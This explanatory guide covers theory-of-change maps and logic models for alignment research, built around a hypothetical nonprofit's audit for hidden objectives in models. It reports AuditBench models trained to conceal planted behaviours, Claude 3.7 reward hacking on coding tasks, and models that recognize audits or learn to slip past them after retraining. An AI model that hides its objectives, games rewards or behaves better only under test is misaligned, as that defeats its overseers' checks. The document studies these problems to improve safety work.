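# Theory-of-change diagrams and logic models for alignment research

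## What these maps are and where they came from

A theory of change is an account of how and why an activity should lead to a stated result, including the conditions it depends on. A logic model is a diagram or table that shows a programme's inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. A logframe, short for logical framework, is a four-by-four table of objectives, indicators, means of verification and assumptions. Aid agencies, charities and government departments have used such maps for about fifty years to plan programmes and to find out afterwards why they worked or did not. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, started using them much more recently.

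The names often overlap. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, listed nine labels that evaluators (people who assess whether programmes work) use for roughly the same idea, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) classes the logframe as one kind of logic model. The most useful distinction comes from Lemire, Porowski and Mumma (2023), in *How We Model Matters*, a guide to drawing these maps. On their account, a logic model lists a programme's parts without specifying which part leads to which, while a theory of change specifies those connections.

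### One programme in three forms

For teaching purposes Funnell and Rogers (2011), in *The Essence of Program Theory*, made up a programme with the name An Apple a Day. It delivers seven apples a week to each participant in the hope of making participants healthier. As a logic model it fits in one row:

| Inputs | Activities | Outputs | Outcomes | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, apples, drivers | Weekly delivery rounds | Seven apples a week at each participant's home | Participants eat the apples | Participants are healthier |

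The logframe for the same programme is bigger because it adds evidence and conditions. The layout below follows *The Logical Framework* (1979), a manual from Practical Concepts Incorporated, the consulting firm behind the format. "Goal" and "purpose" are the logframe's words for impact and outcome. The figures are illustrative.

| | Objective | Indicator | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
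| Goal | Participants are healthier | A tenth fewer days of illness in year two than in the year before the programme | Clinic records | The gains last after deliveries stop |
| Purpose | Participants eat the apples | By month six, four participants in five eat at least five apples a week | Household survey | No epidemic strikes the area |
| Outputs | Ripe apples at each participant's home | Seven sound apples a week at 500 homes from month two | Delivery logs, spot checks | Participants do not sell the apples or give them away |
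| Inputs | Money, apples, drivers | Monthly budget and staff hours | Accounts | Growers can supply ripe apples all year |

The rows connect from the bottom up as a chain of if-then claims. If the money and drivers are in place and growers can supply ripe apples, then the apples arrive. If the apples arrive and participants do not give them away, then participants eat them. Each step from one state to the next is a link. An assumption is a condition that must hold for a link to work but that the project does not bring about.

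A theory of change has to explain why eating apples should make anybody healthier, which neither table does. One explanation might be that deliveries put fresh fruit in the homes of people who seldom buy it, so they eat more fruit. Their intake of vitamin C rises, and their health improves because they had been short of it. But Funnell and Rogers point out that other explanations fit the same boxes. The benefit could come from quercetin, a chemical in the skin of the apple, or from people eating fewer potato chips and doughnuts when they have apples in the house.

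Which explanation is right matters a good deal to somebody who wants to copy the programme in a country where apples are expensive. If the benefit comes from vitamin C, other fresh fruit will serve. If it comes from quercetin, the sensible substitute is red onions, which nobody would think of from the logic model alone. And if the apples work by displacing junk food, an evaluator should record what else participants eat.

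### Output, outcome and impact in alignment research

Most alignment researchers do not train or release the models they want to make safer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, control training and release. Researchers at universities and nonprofits can publish, advise and share tools, and even those on a developer's staff usually need colleagues elsewhere in the company to act on their findings. The effect of their work is therefore indirect and depends on adoption, meaning the use of a research result by those who train, test, deploy or regulate AI systems.

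A hypothetical nonprofit develops an audit that detects hidden objectives in a language model before release. The project's output is what it produces, in this case a paper describing the audit and code that other people can run. The outcome is what others do differently because of that output. Here, a frontier developer starts running the audit on every new model before release. Impact is the final change in the world. The audit finds a hidden objective in a new model, the developer holds the model back and retrains it, and this prevents a harm the model would have done to its users.

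The nonprofit controls only the paper and the code. The developer's staff produce the outcome, and the impact is the absence of an event, which nobody can observe directly. This makes it tempting to count citations of the audit paper instead, though they are some evidence that people have read it and hardly any evidence that a developer now tests its models differently. Practical Concepts Incorporated describes the same temptation in aid work, where project staff would offer a finished school building and a group of trained teachers as proof that education had improved.

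### Where the method came from, 1967 to 1979

The people who developed these maps were mostly trying to explain disappointing results. American governments spent heavily on social programmes in the 1960s, but by 1971, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Readings in Evaluation Research*, the rise in costs was much easier to see than any improvement in services. Comparing conditions before and after a programme could show that it had failed, but gave administrators little idea of what to change.

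In *Evaluative Research* (1967), Suchman distinguished two ways a programme can fail. The staff may never carry out the intended activities, or they may carry them out faithfully and get no effect. Evaluators now call these implementation failure and theory failure. Carol Weiss's 1997 history of the method starts with this distinction, and much of the later work consists of finding ways to apply it.

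The logframe came out of a 1969 study of how USAID evaluated its aid projects, which the agency commissioned from consultants at Practical Concepts Incorporated. They found that objectives were numerous, vague and only loosely tied to what projects did, so evaluators had no plan to compare with what happened. Project managers had to justify their projects by the ultimate benefits but would not take responsibility for those benefits, because too much was outside their control, so they ended up taking responsibility for no results at all. Without agreed targets, evaluators judged projects by their own ideas of good and bad, which led to arguments.

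The consultants' remedy was largely to divide responsibility. A manager is responsible for outputs and must explain any failure to deliver them. To achieve the project's purpose, the manager need only do what a reasonable person would. The assumptions column gives the manager further protection, because superiors who approve the table have accepted that rain, prices or a dock strike could make the project fail, and cannot fairly blame the manager afterwards. This arrangement suits the nonprofit with its audit rather well, since it can promise a sound audit but not what a developer will do with it.

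Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner, the main designers of the logframe, drew on how early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine were managed. They also wanted project staff to treat a plan as a set of scientific hypotheses, with more uncertainty at each higher level. USAID tried the logframe in 1970 and was using it in 30 country programmes by the end of 1971. Canada's aid agency tested it in 1974 and decided a year later to apply it worldwide. Most of the criticism from aid workers came well after that decision.

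Meanwhile, evaluators of social programmes in the United States were working on something looser. In her 1972 textbook *Evaluation Research*, Weiss drew a diagram of a scheme in which teachers visit pupils' homes to improve the pupils' reading, with several routes from the visit to the reading score. A teacher who understands the home culture may teach in terms the pupil finds easier to follow. Parents who learn what the school expects may help with homework and make sure the child attends. The visit may also reveal a health or emotional problem that the child then gets help for. Weiss called the diagram a "process model" and urged evaluators to collect data on its links. As far as she could later discover, no earlier text had proposed basing an evaluation on a programme's theory.

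A third version came from agriculture. Cooperative Extension, a service that American universities run with government money, teaches farmers and households practical skills. Much like alignment researchers, its staff relied on other people to put their work into practice, since they did not farm the land themselves. Claude Bennett, an Extension evaluation specialist, set out a ladder of seven levels in the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Analyzing Impacts of Extension Programs* (1976): inputs; activities; people's involvement; their reactions; changes in their knowledge, attitudes, skills and aspirations; changes in practice; and end results. A target at the sixth level might be that 80 per cent of farmers adopt a better variety of wheat within two years of its release.

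Bennett's main point was that evidence of impact gets stronger toward the top of the ladder but also harder and more expensive to collect. Farmers change their practices months or years after the lesson, on scattered farms, and by then another agency or source of information may have contributed. He based these guidelines on experience and plausibility, and admitted that nobody had tested them systematically. He also conceded that people do not always climb the ladder in order, and may change what they do before they change their minds. Even so, the trade-off describes alignment research well, since papers and attendance at talks are easier to count than changes inside a company.

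Joseph Wholey's "evaluability assessment" was a check, made before any formal study, on whether the reasoning that connects a programme's inputs to its desired outcomes gave it a decent chance of success. Evaluators had reason to check this because, according to University of Wisconsin Extension's *Background Information on Logic Models*, they were repeatedly asked to measure the impact of programmes whose goals were vague, or which turned out not to exist in any form that could produce the expected results. Wholey's 1979 book *Evaluation: Promise and Performance* is the usual citation for the first use of the term "logic model".

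### Weiss's argument for stating the steps

The phrase "theory of change" became popular through work on poor neighbourhoods. In the early 1990s, American foundations were paying for community initiatives that tried to improve health care, schools, housing and employment in one place at once. The Aspen Institute, a policy organization, ran a roundtable on these initiatives, and Weiss sat on its steering committee for evaluation. The roundtable's 1995 book on the subject contains an essay by Weiss, which she expected to stay obscure. The Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* credits the essay with popularizing the term.

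Such initiatives were hard to evaluate because nobody can assign neighbourhoods to them at random, at least not in useful numbers, and city-wide statistics on crime or unemployment change for many other reasons. Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, proposed that evaluators write down the programme's theory in as much detail as possible and then follow it step by step. Her example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. Put briefly, the scheme teaches skills and the trainees get jobs. Weiss broke this into fifteen small steps, including that news of the training reaches the young people, they sign up, they attend regularly, the trainers teach well, the trainees absorb the lessons and look for work, suitable jobs exist nearby, employers hire them, and they stay. Any of these steps can fail, and many do. She noted that the best such programmes raised employment by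 perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, and that part of the gain from a celebrated scheme in San Diego had faded after five years.

An evaluator who has data on each step can report where the chain broke. Weiss thought that tracking an effect from one stage to the next would also make it more plausible that the programme, and not outside events, caused the result. She later conceded that such tracking cannot rule out every rival explanation.

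Writing down a program's theory has some benefits before anyone collects data. Weiss imagines a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours. Each acts on a different theory, and their efforts may cancel out. Writing the theories down exposes the disagreement and lets people compare their assumptions with what others have already found. In the foundations' documents, Weiss found an assumption that about half a million dollars a year per community would make a significant difference, although the War on Poverty of the 1960s had spent vastly more. She also found an assumption that separate public services would coordinate, though every study she knew of had shown how hard this is to achieve.

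A programme can also rely on prior evidence for some of its causal links. Evaluators of stop-smoking courses only need to find out whether people stop, because medical researchers established long ago that stopping improves health. Alignment research has few links that firm. If a developer adopts the audit, evaluators have no comparable body of evidence for estimating how much harm this has avoided.

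Weiss acknowledged several difficulties. Practitioners who work by intuition may dislike having to analyze their ideas, agreement between them may be painful to reach, and a published theory gives opponents something to attack. The most serious difficulty is testing, because a theory stated in general enough terms is consistent with any data. Weiss concluded that people who hold a theory must also state what they do *not* assume, because otherwise nobody can tell when the evidence contradicts it.

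### Theory failure and implementation failure

If the apple programme ends and participants are no healthier, an evaluator who knows only that much cannot tell whether the idea was wrong or the programme was carried out poorly. With a record of each step, Funnell and Rogers can distinguish these cases. If the apples never arrived, the failure was in implementation. If they arrived but people didn't eat them, the programme was wrong to assume that delivering apples would lead people to eat them. If people ate them but their vitamin C levels did not rise, or the levels rose but health stayed the same, the theory failed at a later link. Health may also improve even though vitamin C levels do not. The programme then looks like a success, but its theory is wrong, and anyone who copies it with a different fruit may see no benefit.

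Bad delivery is a reason to fix the delivery and try again, whereas a broken link is a reason to change the dose, the target group or the whole idea. A team that confuses the two may drop a good idea because it was delivered badly, or spend years improving the delivery of a bad one.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines implementation failure as staff not delivering outputs, and theory failure as delivered outputs making no difference. By that definition, it is a theory failure if the nonprofit publishes a sound audit and no developer ever runs it, though the researchers will be inclined to see it as someone else's failure. The nonprofit's plan included a claim that developers adopt good published audits, and that claim was false. Another kind of theory failure would occur if a developer ran the audit exactly as the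 paper describes and missed a hidden objective, because a method that worked on the nonprofit's small test models did not work on a much larger one. An example of implementation failure would be code that the nonprofit never finished.

### How the maps spread, and what got lost

Logic models spread from evaluators to ordinary administration during the 1990s. A 1993 law, the Government Performance and Results Act, pushed US federal agencies to connect their spending to results as well as activities. United Way, a network of charities that raises money for local services, published material on measuring outcomes in 1996 and became a leader in using logic models to do so. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation, a grant-maker in Michigan, had its own *Logic Model Development Guide* by 2001. Wisconsin's extension service, which had been building its model since 1995, credits United Way and Kellogg, along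 with Bennett's ladder and the USAID logframe. By 2007, Rogers reported, many organizations and funders required a logic model or a programme theory with every proposal. Some alignment funders have since adopted the practice in their grant forms.

Rogers thought many of them had adopted five or so boxes in a row with unlabelled arrows between them. She considered this a good start for an organization used to thinking only about its activities, but a serious mistake if treated as the whole method. BetterEvaluation's *Using logic models and theories of change better in evaluation* lists the lack of any actual theory among the common problems with theories of change. Weiss had seen something similar in 1997, when she and a graduate student, Jo Birckmayer, reviewed about thirty evaluations that had some claim to being based on theory. Many of the evaluators had described a theory but collected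 no data on its crucial parts.

Daniel Stufflebeam concluded in 2001 that the approach had little to recommend it, because doing it properly is usually not feasible and doing it badly can cause harm. Rogers replied that good examples exist, and that evaluators can improve a weak theory by drawing on existing research and by asking the people a programme serves how they think it works. Her reply shows that the approach can be done well, but it doesn't really answer the complaint that most users won't manage it.

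Weiss argued that evaluators kept confusing what a programme does with what makes it work. In her example, pregnancies fall after a contraceptive counselling programme. The counselling is the activity, and the mechanism is the change it produces for the women who attend, which could be new knowledge, more confidence, a weaker taboo, or a shift of power between them and their partners. An arrow from "audit published" to "developer changes its tests" also leaves out the mechanism. Somebody at the company needs a reason to run the audit, and the time and authority to do it. A map that omits that reason doesn't help the nonprofit decide whom to talk to or what to build.

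## Drawing the pathway from a research project to safer AI systems

A team can draw a map that includes these mechanisms in six steps. The team sets the end result and a date, maps backward from that result, names who must act at each link, states the mechanism behind each arrow, adds other routes, and checks that its own activities reach the first link. The project comes last because researchers who start with their own work can nearly always find some path from it to safer AI, whereas starting from the end result may show them that the path doesn't include their work.

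Suppose the nonprofit with the audit has six researchers and a grant that runs from January 2027 to the end of 2028.

### The end result and the date

"Safer AI" is too vague to start from, because almost any result could be drawn as the step before it. The nonprofit chooses a narrower outcome: by the end of 2028, a frontier developer has used the audit to protect users from a harm that a model's hidden objective would have caused.

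A deadline can be a calendar date or a level of capability, and in AI research it helps to state both. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), a strategy essay from Claude's developer, Anthropic, presents audits as the main defence against misaligned models, but concedes that they will probably work less well once models reason much better than people do. An audit that works on models at about the level of a human expert might be useless on their successors, so the nonprofit limits its claim to the expert-level models.

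The team also has to decide whom it is trying to protect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use inside the company. An audit just before release would come too late to prevent a catastrophe from earlier internal use. The nonprofit can still choose to protect users, but it should know that this leaves out the risk from internal use.

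Some organizations want several end results. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five, including that the technical problems of AI safety are solved and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. A large company can perhaps pursue that many, but a team of six probably can't. If the team puts several end results on one map, it will be tempted to claim success at whichever happens to come true. If it does have two aims, it should draw a separate map for each.

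### Mapping backward

The team now asks what must be true just before the end result, and then just before that. Users escape the harm if the developer retrains the model before release. That happens only if people with the power to delay a release believe the audit's finding. There is no finding unless the developer's staff run the audit, and they won't bother unless it works on models as large as theirs. Nobody is likely to offer such models for testing until the method has worked on smaller research models. Read from the project forward, the map has five links:

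```
A prototype audit, and research models with planted objectives
    |
    |  (1) the method works on research models
    v
The audit finds the planted objectives
    |
    |  (2) it carries over to frontier models
    v
The audit can find hidden objectives in the largest models
    |
    |  (3) a developer adopts it in pre-release testing
    v
The developer's staff run it on every new model
    |
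    |  (4) the developer acts on its findings
    v
The developer holds back and retrains a model
    |
    |  (5) acting on them averts harm
    v
END RESULT, by December 2028:
users escape a harm the model would have done
```

If the same team had mapped forward, it would have started from the audit and asked what it leads to, probably listing a paper, a conference talk, attention from developers, better testing and safer models. Forward maps tend to be detailed near the project and vague near the result, and people who draw them miss conditions that nobody on the team is responsible for. Working backward makes the nonprofit consider the people who approve releases, and therefore the problem of false alarms, which it might otherwise have missed.

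A backward map shows only the states that lead to the goal, so it leaves out everything else the project might cause. Lemire and colleagues advise people who draw these maps to consider side effects and effects opposite to the intended one. Backward mapping can also produce a plan that suits some other organization instead. Once the map is drawn, it helps to read it forward and ask at each state what else could follow.

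### Who acts, and why they would

The nonprofit writes an actor beside each link, along with the reason it expects the link to hold. The actor is a person or team with a particular job, because "the industry" cannot adopt an audit.

| Link | Who must act | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Works on research models | The nonprofit's researchers | A planted objective leaves traces in a model's answers, and the audit's questions bring them out |
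| 2. Carries over to frontier models | The same researchers, and developer staff who give them access | Objectives that arise in larger models leave similar traces |
| 3. Adoption | The staff who run a developer's alignment tests | The audit catches problems that their existing tests miss |
| 4. Action on findings | The training team, and whoever approves releases | They believe the finding and think a delay is worth its cost |
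| 5. Harm averted | The training team | Retraining removes the objective and doesn't merely teach the model to hide it |

Experiments already provide evidence about the links nearest the project. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 copies of an open language model and trained the copies not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each copy and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the right answer was among the ten in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best extra tool, in which a second model writes many varied texts for the copy to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

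Most of the gain came from copies that had learned the behaviour by reading documents about it, where the agent succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. The gain largely disappeared with copies that had learned from example conversations and then had the tougher training against confession. A claim that a method "works on research models" therefore has to specify which ones. A frontier model might also acquire a hidden objective in a way that neither kind of copy imitates.

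The same experiments help in deciding how much detail to draw. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent, which underused them, mistook noise for signal, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The audit's output may likewise contain the answer and its reader may still miss it. Because these steps can fail separately, the nonprofit might reasonably split its first link in two. Splitting also makes sense where different people have to act. *Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (2020), a working paper from a research consortium on international development, recommends a much more detailed map for predicting whether a programme will succeed, but a six-person team can stop splitting links once the resulting pieces would all fail together.

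To get its audit adopted, the nonprofit needs to know what developers already do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of the company's safety goals, says that the company runs an automated alignment assessment for every model it assesses, so the nonprofit would be adding a test to an existing set. The roadmap also says that the company tried checking a sample of its training data against its written principles for Claude. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and the company stopped running it routinely. Developers could easily stop running the nonprofit's audit for the same reason, even if it worked.

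Competition for staff might also give developers a reason to adopt a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his own strategy, but it identifies who acts and why others would respond, as a mechanism should. It also suggests that the nonprofit could publish which developers run the audit so that job candidates can ask about it.

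There is some precedent for developers acting on findings. During the development of Claude 3.7, Anthropic found signs that the model was reward hacking on coding tasks, seeking high scores without doing the work as intended, and partly corrected this by adjusting the model's training. In November 2026 the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A developer will evidently sometimes accept delay, though a general pause differs from a response to one audit result. The ten guesses in the AuditBench experiments show why an audit result may be harder to act on. One right guess in ten is a fair score for comparing research tools, but an executive with a launch date would also have to deal with the other nine guesses.

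Averting harm depends on how retraining changes the model. Repeatedly retraining until the audit finds nothing favours models that can get past the audit, a risk Anthropic acknowledges in its essay. The company thinks about six independent tests would make this risk manageable, whereas two or three might fail after a few rounds. The nonprofit therefore has a reason to make its audit different from the tests developers already have.

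### Other routes, and the way in

A single chain is easy to read and shows where a plan could fail. A network shows more accurately how research spreads, but readers can lose track of the main argument. The nonprofit does best to finish the chain first, then add only the routes that would change what it does.

Apollo Research does much the same work as the imaginary nonprofit, and its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) is a good source of candidate pathways. In one, auditors find a dangerous model and the developer doesn't deploy it. Another goes through research, because developers who can catch a misaligned model before release can try several training methods without having to succeed the first time. In a third, auditors show policymakers a misaligned model, and the policymakers require safety measures.

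The route through government matters most to the nonprofit because a law might require a developer to adopt the audit if none does so voluntarily. Apollo Research thought regulatory authority was necessary anyway to ensure that auditors' recommendations improve safety. But all of these routes depend on the audit method working.

The diagram should include at least one route that leads to harm. Apollo Research lists false confidence among the limits of auditing, and a developer that trusts an audit that found no problems may watch the released model less closely. Drawing this arrow reminds the nonprofit to report what its audit cannot detect. Some arrows will also loop back on themselves, and these need to be drawn differently.

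The last step is to compare the map with the work plan. Lemire and colleagues note that some evaluators separate a "theory of action", which covers what a programme will do, from the theory of how change happens. The nonprofit's theory of action is to build a prototype, test it on twenty models it trains itself, publish a paper and speak at two conferences. This plan doesn't fully cover the five links. Success on the team's own models is weak evidence for the first link, since the team knows what it hid in them. The AuditBench models are public, so the nonprofit can test on those as well. The plan also has no step for getting access to a frontier model. The team might do better to replace one conference trip with a visit to a developer's testing staff, before the design is final, to ask what would persuade them to run the audit. Because the links are this specific, the team can also start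 assigning a probability to each.

### Research as a product or as a stock of expertise

The five-link map treats the audit as a product for one kind of decision, whether to release a given model. Dafoe (2020) questioned this way of thinking in *AI Governance*, an essay on how AI policy research has an effect. He described research as creating assets that somebody later uses to make an important decision. These assets include not only written answers to specific questions but also competent advisers, a shared sense of the risks, and the credibility and contacts that get an expert a hearing.

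Dafoe uses the term "product model" for the narrow view that research is only as valuable as its written answers. This model suits well-defined problems, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, and it suits grant applicants, who are rewarded for telling a concrete story. In his alternative, the field-building model, most of the value lies in the people and connections that research develops. He personally estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product, and he believed the product model undervalues AI safety research too.

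Dafoe's main argument is that nobody can foresee the decisions well enough to prepare answers. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see early that such weapons would need global control. But when governments attempted it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, technical details and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe thinks a plan written many years ahead would almost certainly have failed, but a range of experts could have helped if they were able to adapt what they knew and the people in power trusted them.

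Redrawn on this model, the audit project looks different:

```
The audit project, 2027-2028
    |
    |-- six researchers who have seen audits fail and know why
    |-- working contacts on developers' testing teams
    |-- a reputation for sound results
    v
People with the skill and standing to advise
    |
    |  a decision-maker consults them or hires them
    v
A decision that nobody can specify in 2027
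(whether to release a model after ambiguous audit results,
or what a law should require of outside evaluators)
    |
    |  their advice changes what the decision-maker does
    v
Less harm than there would otherwise have been
```

If the method doesn't carry over to frontier models, the second link in the original map fails and the project has achieved nothing. On the redrawn map this failure matters much less, because researchers who understand why an audit failed may be just the people a developer needs. But almost any project can claim to be building expertise, so the nonprofit should at least name the kinds of decision it has in mind, who will make them, and how its researchers would come to be involved.

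If the nonprofit chose this map, it would also spend more on training junior staff and less on polishing code. The change may be smaller than it looks, because Dafoe thought the best way to build a field might still be to focus on good research products.

### Bowman's "Checklist"

*The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) sets out what a company like Anthropic would need to do for the development of superhuman AI to go well. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, stressed that the essay was his own view and not a commitment by the company. The essay's three chapters are divided by the capability of the best models rather than by calendar date. They are in chronological order, but most of the reasoning works backward.

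In the last chapter AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman gives the company no tasks there because by then it would probably be too late to recover from a major error. Developers must therefore solve the core problems of alignment before that chapter begins, or solve something nearly as hard that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. He expected AI systems about as able as human researchers to do much of this work in the middle chapter. Those systems have to be trustworthy first, so an early task, for 2024 and the years just after, was to align them well enough to get useful research out of them. This led him to scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks too complex for people to check easily.

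Bowman was unusually clear about where research gets used. He expected Anthropic to approve its more dangerous models on the basis of safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe under some circumstances. Much of the company's technical safety work, he wrote, "will ultimately have impact by being included in these safety cases", and he wanted to rank research projects by how likely they were to contribute to one. In his account, safety teams build the case, a separate stress-testing team challenges it, and the board decides, with support from outside partners. There was no widely trusted outside organization that could judge such cases, and Bowman considered this the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address.

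The middle of the map is its weakest part. Bowman expected automated researchers, which did not exist yet, to work out how to align a superhuman system, but could not say how they would do it. One long reply to *The Checklist* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, proposed that developers instead aim for AI that people could trust at least as much as well-regarded humans, and put much more effort into delaying the point at which anyone had to build something superhuman. Changing the end point also changes the tasks just before it.

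Anthropic has since published several documents that cover the same ground. *Putting up Bumpers* largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety in favour of catching and fixing mistakes. In February 2026 the company substantially revised the scaling policy around which Bowman had organized his chapters. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The roadmap now gives goals with target dates and a log of changes. In October 2026 Anthropic retired its alignment goal while it considers which goals work best, so the roadmap has dated goals for security and policy but none for alignment.

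The idea of a safety case has lasted better. The August 2026 risk report sets out its argument in numbered claims, including one that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. A researcher with a better audit can point to the exact claim it would strengthen or undermine. The need for outside judges has also been partly met, since Amodei reports that independent evaluators have started work inside the company. The pause on releases matches another of Bowman's items, preparing to pause or withdraw models. Bowman also had in mind a halt to development, which Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable.

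### Common drawing faults

Most faults are in the arrows. Davies (2018), in *Representing theories of change*, considered poor description of the connections between events a widespread weakness, and identified six structural problems in examples from the internet. Three faults are especially common in maps of research, and the nonprofit could commit all of them in one line:

```
Publish the audit --> Influence developers --> Safer models
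```

The second arrow, from influenced developers to safer models, has no actor. Influencing developers makes models safer only if somebody changes how those developers train or release them. If the team can't label an arrow with the job title of the person who would act, it has a gap to investigate before it spends more money.

"Influence" is too vague to serve as a link, because it could mean that an engineer read the paper, that a manager fears bad publicity, or that the company hired one of the nonprofit's researchers. Each of these calls for different work. It helps to ask what a particular person would do next month that they would not have done otherwise, and to write that on the map.

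The largest gap is between publication and use. After the paper appears, a member of a developer's testing team has to hear of it, reproduce the result on one of the company's own models, and show colleagues that the method finds something their tests miss. Then somebody has to provide computing time and an engineer to maintain the code, and the people who approve releases have to agree in advance what result would cause a delay. The nonprofit can help with much of this by writing clear instructions, measuring false alarms and offering to run the first tests itself. It has less power over whether a company wants outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, includes clearer and stronger incentives among the conditions for wider adoption, but a six-person research team cannot supply them.

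## Listing assumptions and deciding which ones the plan rests on

The nonprofit's plan depends on conditions that six researchers cannot create, and stronger incentives for outside audits are only one of them. A plan of any size has dozens of these assumptions. Most don't deserve attention, because the plan would still work if they failed or because they are unlikely to fail. One method for finding the rest comes from the US Army's attempts to plan 30 years ahead.

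### Assumption-based planning

The planners of Army 21, the Army's long-range exercise, had started by extrapolating trends into a most likely future. That is sensible when the most likely future has at least an even chance of arriving, but after the Soviet Union collapsed no single future did. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, proposed starting instead from something planners can know, which is what their existing plan takes for granted. They worked at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and their method has five steps:

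1. Find the assumptions. Any claim about the future that underlies the plan counts, even if everybody in the organization considers it a fact.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could break it before the plan's end date.
3. Set signposts, which are observable events that show an assumption failing or holding.
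4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to turn out as the planners would like.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails anyway.

The term "load-bearing" comes from Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which explains the steps using a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest is free that evening is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable on a first date, though much less so on a spouse's birthday. A forecast of rain is a signpost. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs is a hedge.

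For Army 21, the RAND team read the Army's draft concept for future operations, interviewed its writers, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. The team then asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to work out what the Army was now for. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought both possible and important. The team matched these changes to the assumptions and chose four assumptions to explore at a three-day workshop.

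One of the four was that American long-range weapons would remain effective. The Army had not stated this assumption, although its concept depended on it, and Dewar reports that discovering it led to changes in the doctrine. Signposts were easy to define because a rival normally demonstrates a countermeasure well before fielding it. The workshop participants had more trouble defining signposts for the assumption that the Army would keep its main role in maintaining global stability. One United Nations peacekeeping mission proves little, and they could not think of any single event that would settle the matter.

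Planners have since used the method in the four larger US armed services, a water district, a small nonprofit and a Fortune 100 company. The evidence that it works is mostly its developers' reports that users find it helpful. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective. In late 2000, Dewar pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

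The method also needs a plan that involves hard choices. When the RAND team tried it on a ranked list of all the equipment the Army would want regardless of cost, they found only very general assumptions, because the list covered almost anything that could happen. A research agenda without a budget has the same problem. The nonprofit's plan is a better candidate because the nonprofit has only six people and two years, so it has already had to leave things out.

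### Finding the unstated assumptions

The nonprofit can start by going through its five links and asking what would make each one fail even if the step before it had succeeded. Without that condition, the team will tend to blame every failure on a weak audit. Suppose the audit works on frontier models. A developer's staff might still not run it, because it uses too much computing time in the week before a launch or because the company's lawyers won't allow outside code near an unreleased model. Reversing each reason gives an assumption, in this case that the audit needs little enough computing time to run before a launch and that the lawyers will permit it.

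Choices in the plan can also reveal assumptions. Dewar and colleagues note that a promise to produce the best soldiers reveals little, since no army would plan to produce bad ones. A decision to stress attack over defence, however, depends on beliefs about the enemy. Similarly, "we will do rigorous research" is uninformative, but "we will publish all our code" assumes that publication won't help anybody train models to get past the audit.

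Planning can add new assumptions. Dewar describes a company that responds to a competitor by refitting its factories in a novel way, and then depends on equipment arriving on time and interest rates staying steady. Similarly, if the nonprofit asks a developer for access to a large model, it will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and its plan to publish would then depend on the terms.

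Outsiders are good at noticing what a team takes for granted. Dewar recommends giving them the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, which invites them to add something obvious. The nonprofit could also borrow the Army 21 exercise and let each researcher ask ten yes-or-no questions about December 2028, probably including whether developers still release their best models, before deciding whether the plan still makes sense.

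A list of known difficulties can serve as a last check. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 13 and gives the number of research agendas that address each. Twenty-nine agendas address the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations, but only three address the possibility that somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. The nonprofit's plan doesn't address that possibility. It aims to protect users of one developer's model, so it can still succeed, but the omission limits what it can achieve.

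### The assumptions behind the audit

The table contains eight of the nonprofit's assumptions. The dates and thresholds are illustrative.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerability | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gives the team access to a large model by the end of 2027 | Yes | High: none has agreed | No signed agreement by June 2027 | Ask two developers' testing staff what they would need | Use the largest open models |
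| Objectives that arise by themselves leave the same traces as planted ones | Yes | High: they may form differently | A developer finds a real case and the audit misses it | None | Plant objectives in several different ways |
| Models do not recognize the audit and behave better because of it | Yes | High: already weakening | Models mention a test in more than one run in ten | Write questions from real conversations, and keep some private | Add a method that examines a model's internal activity |
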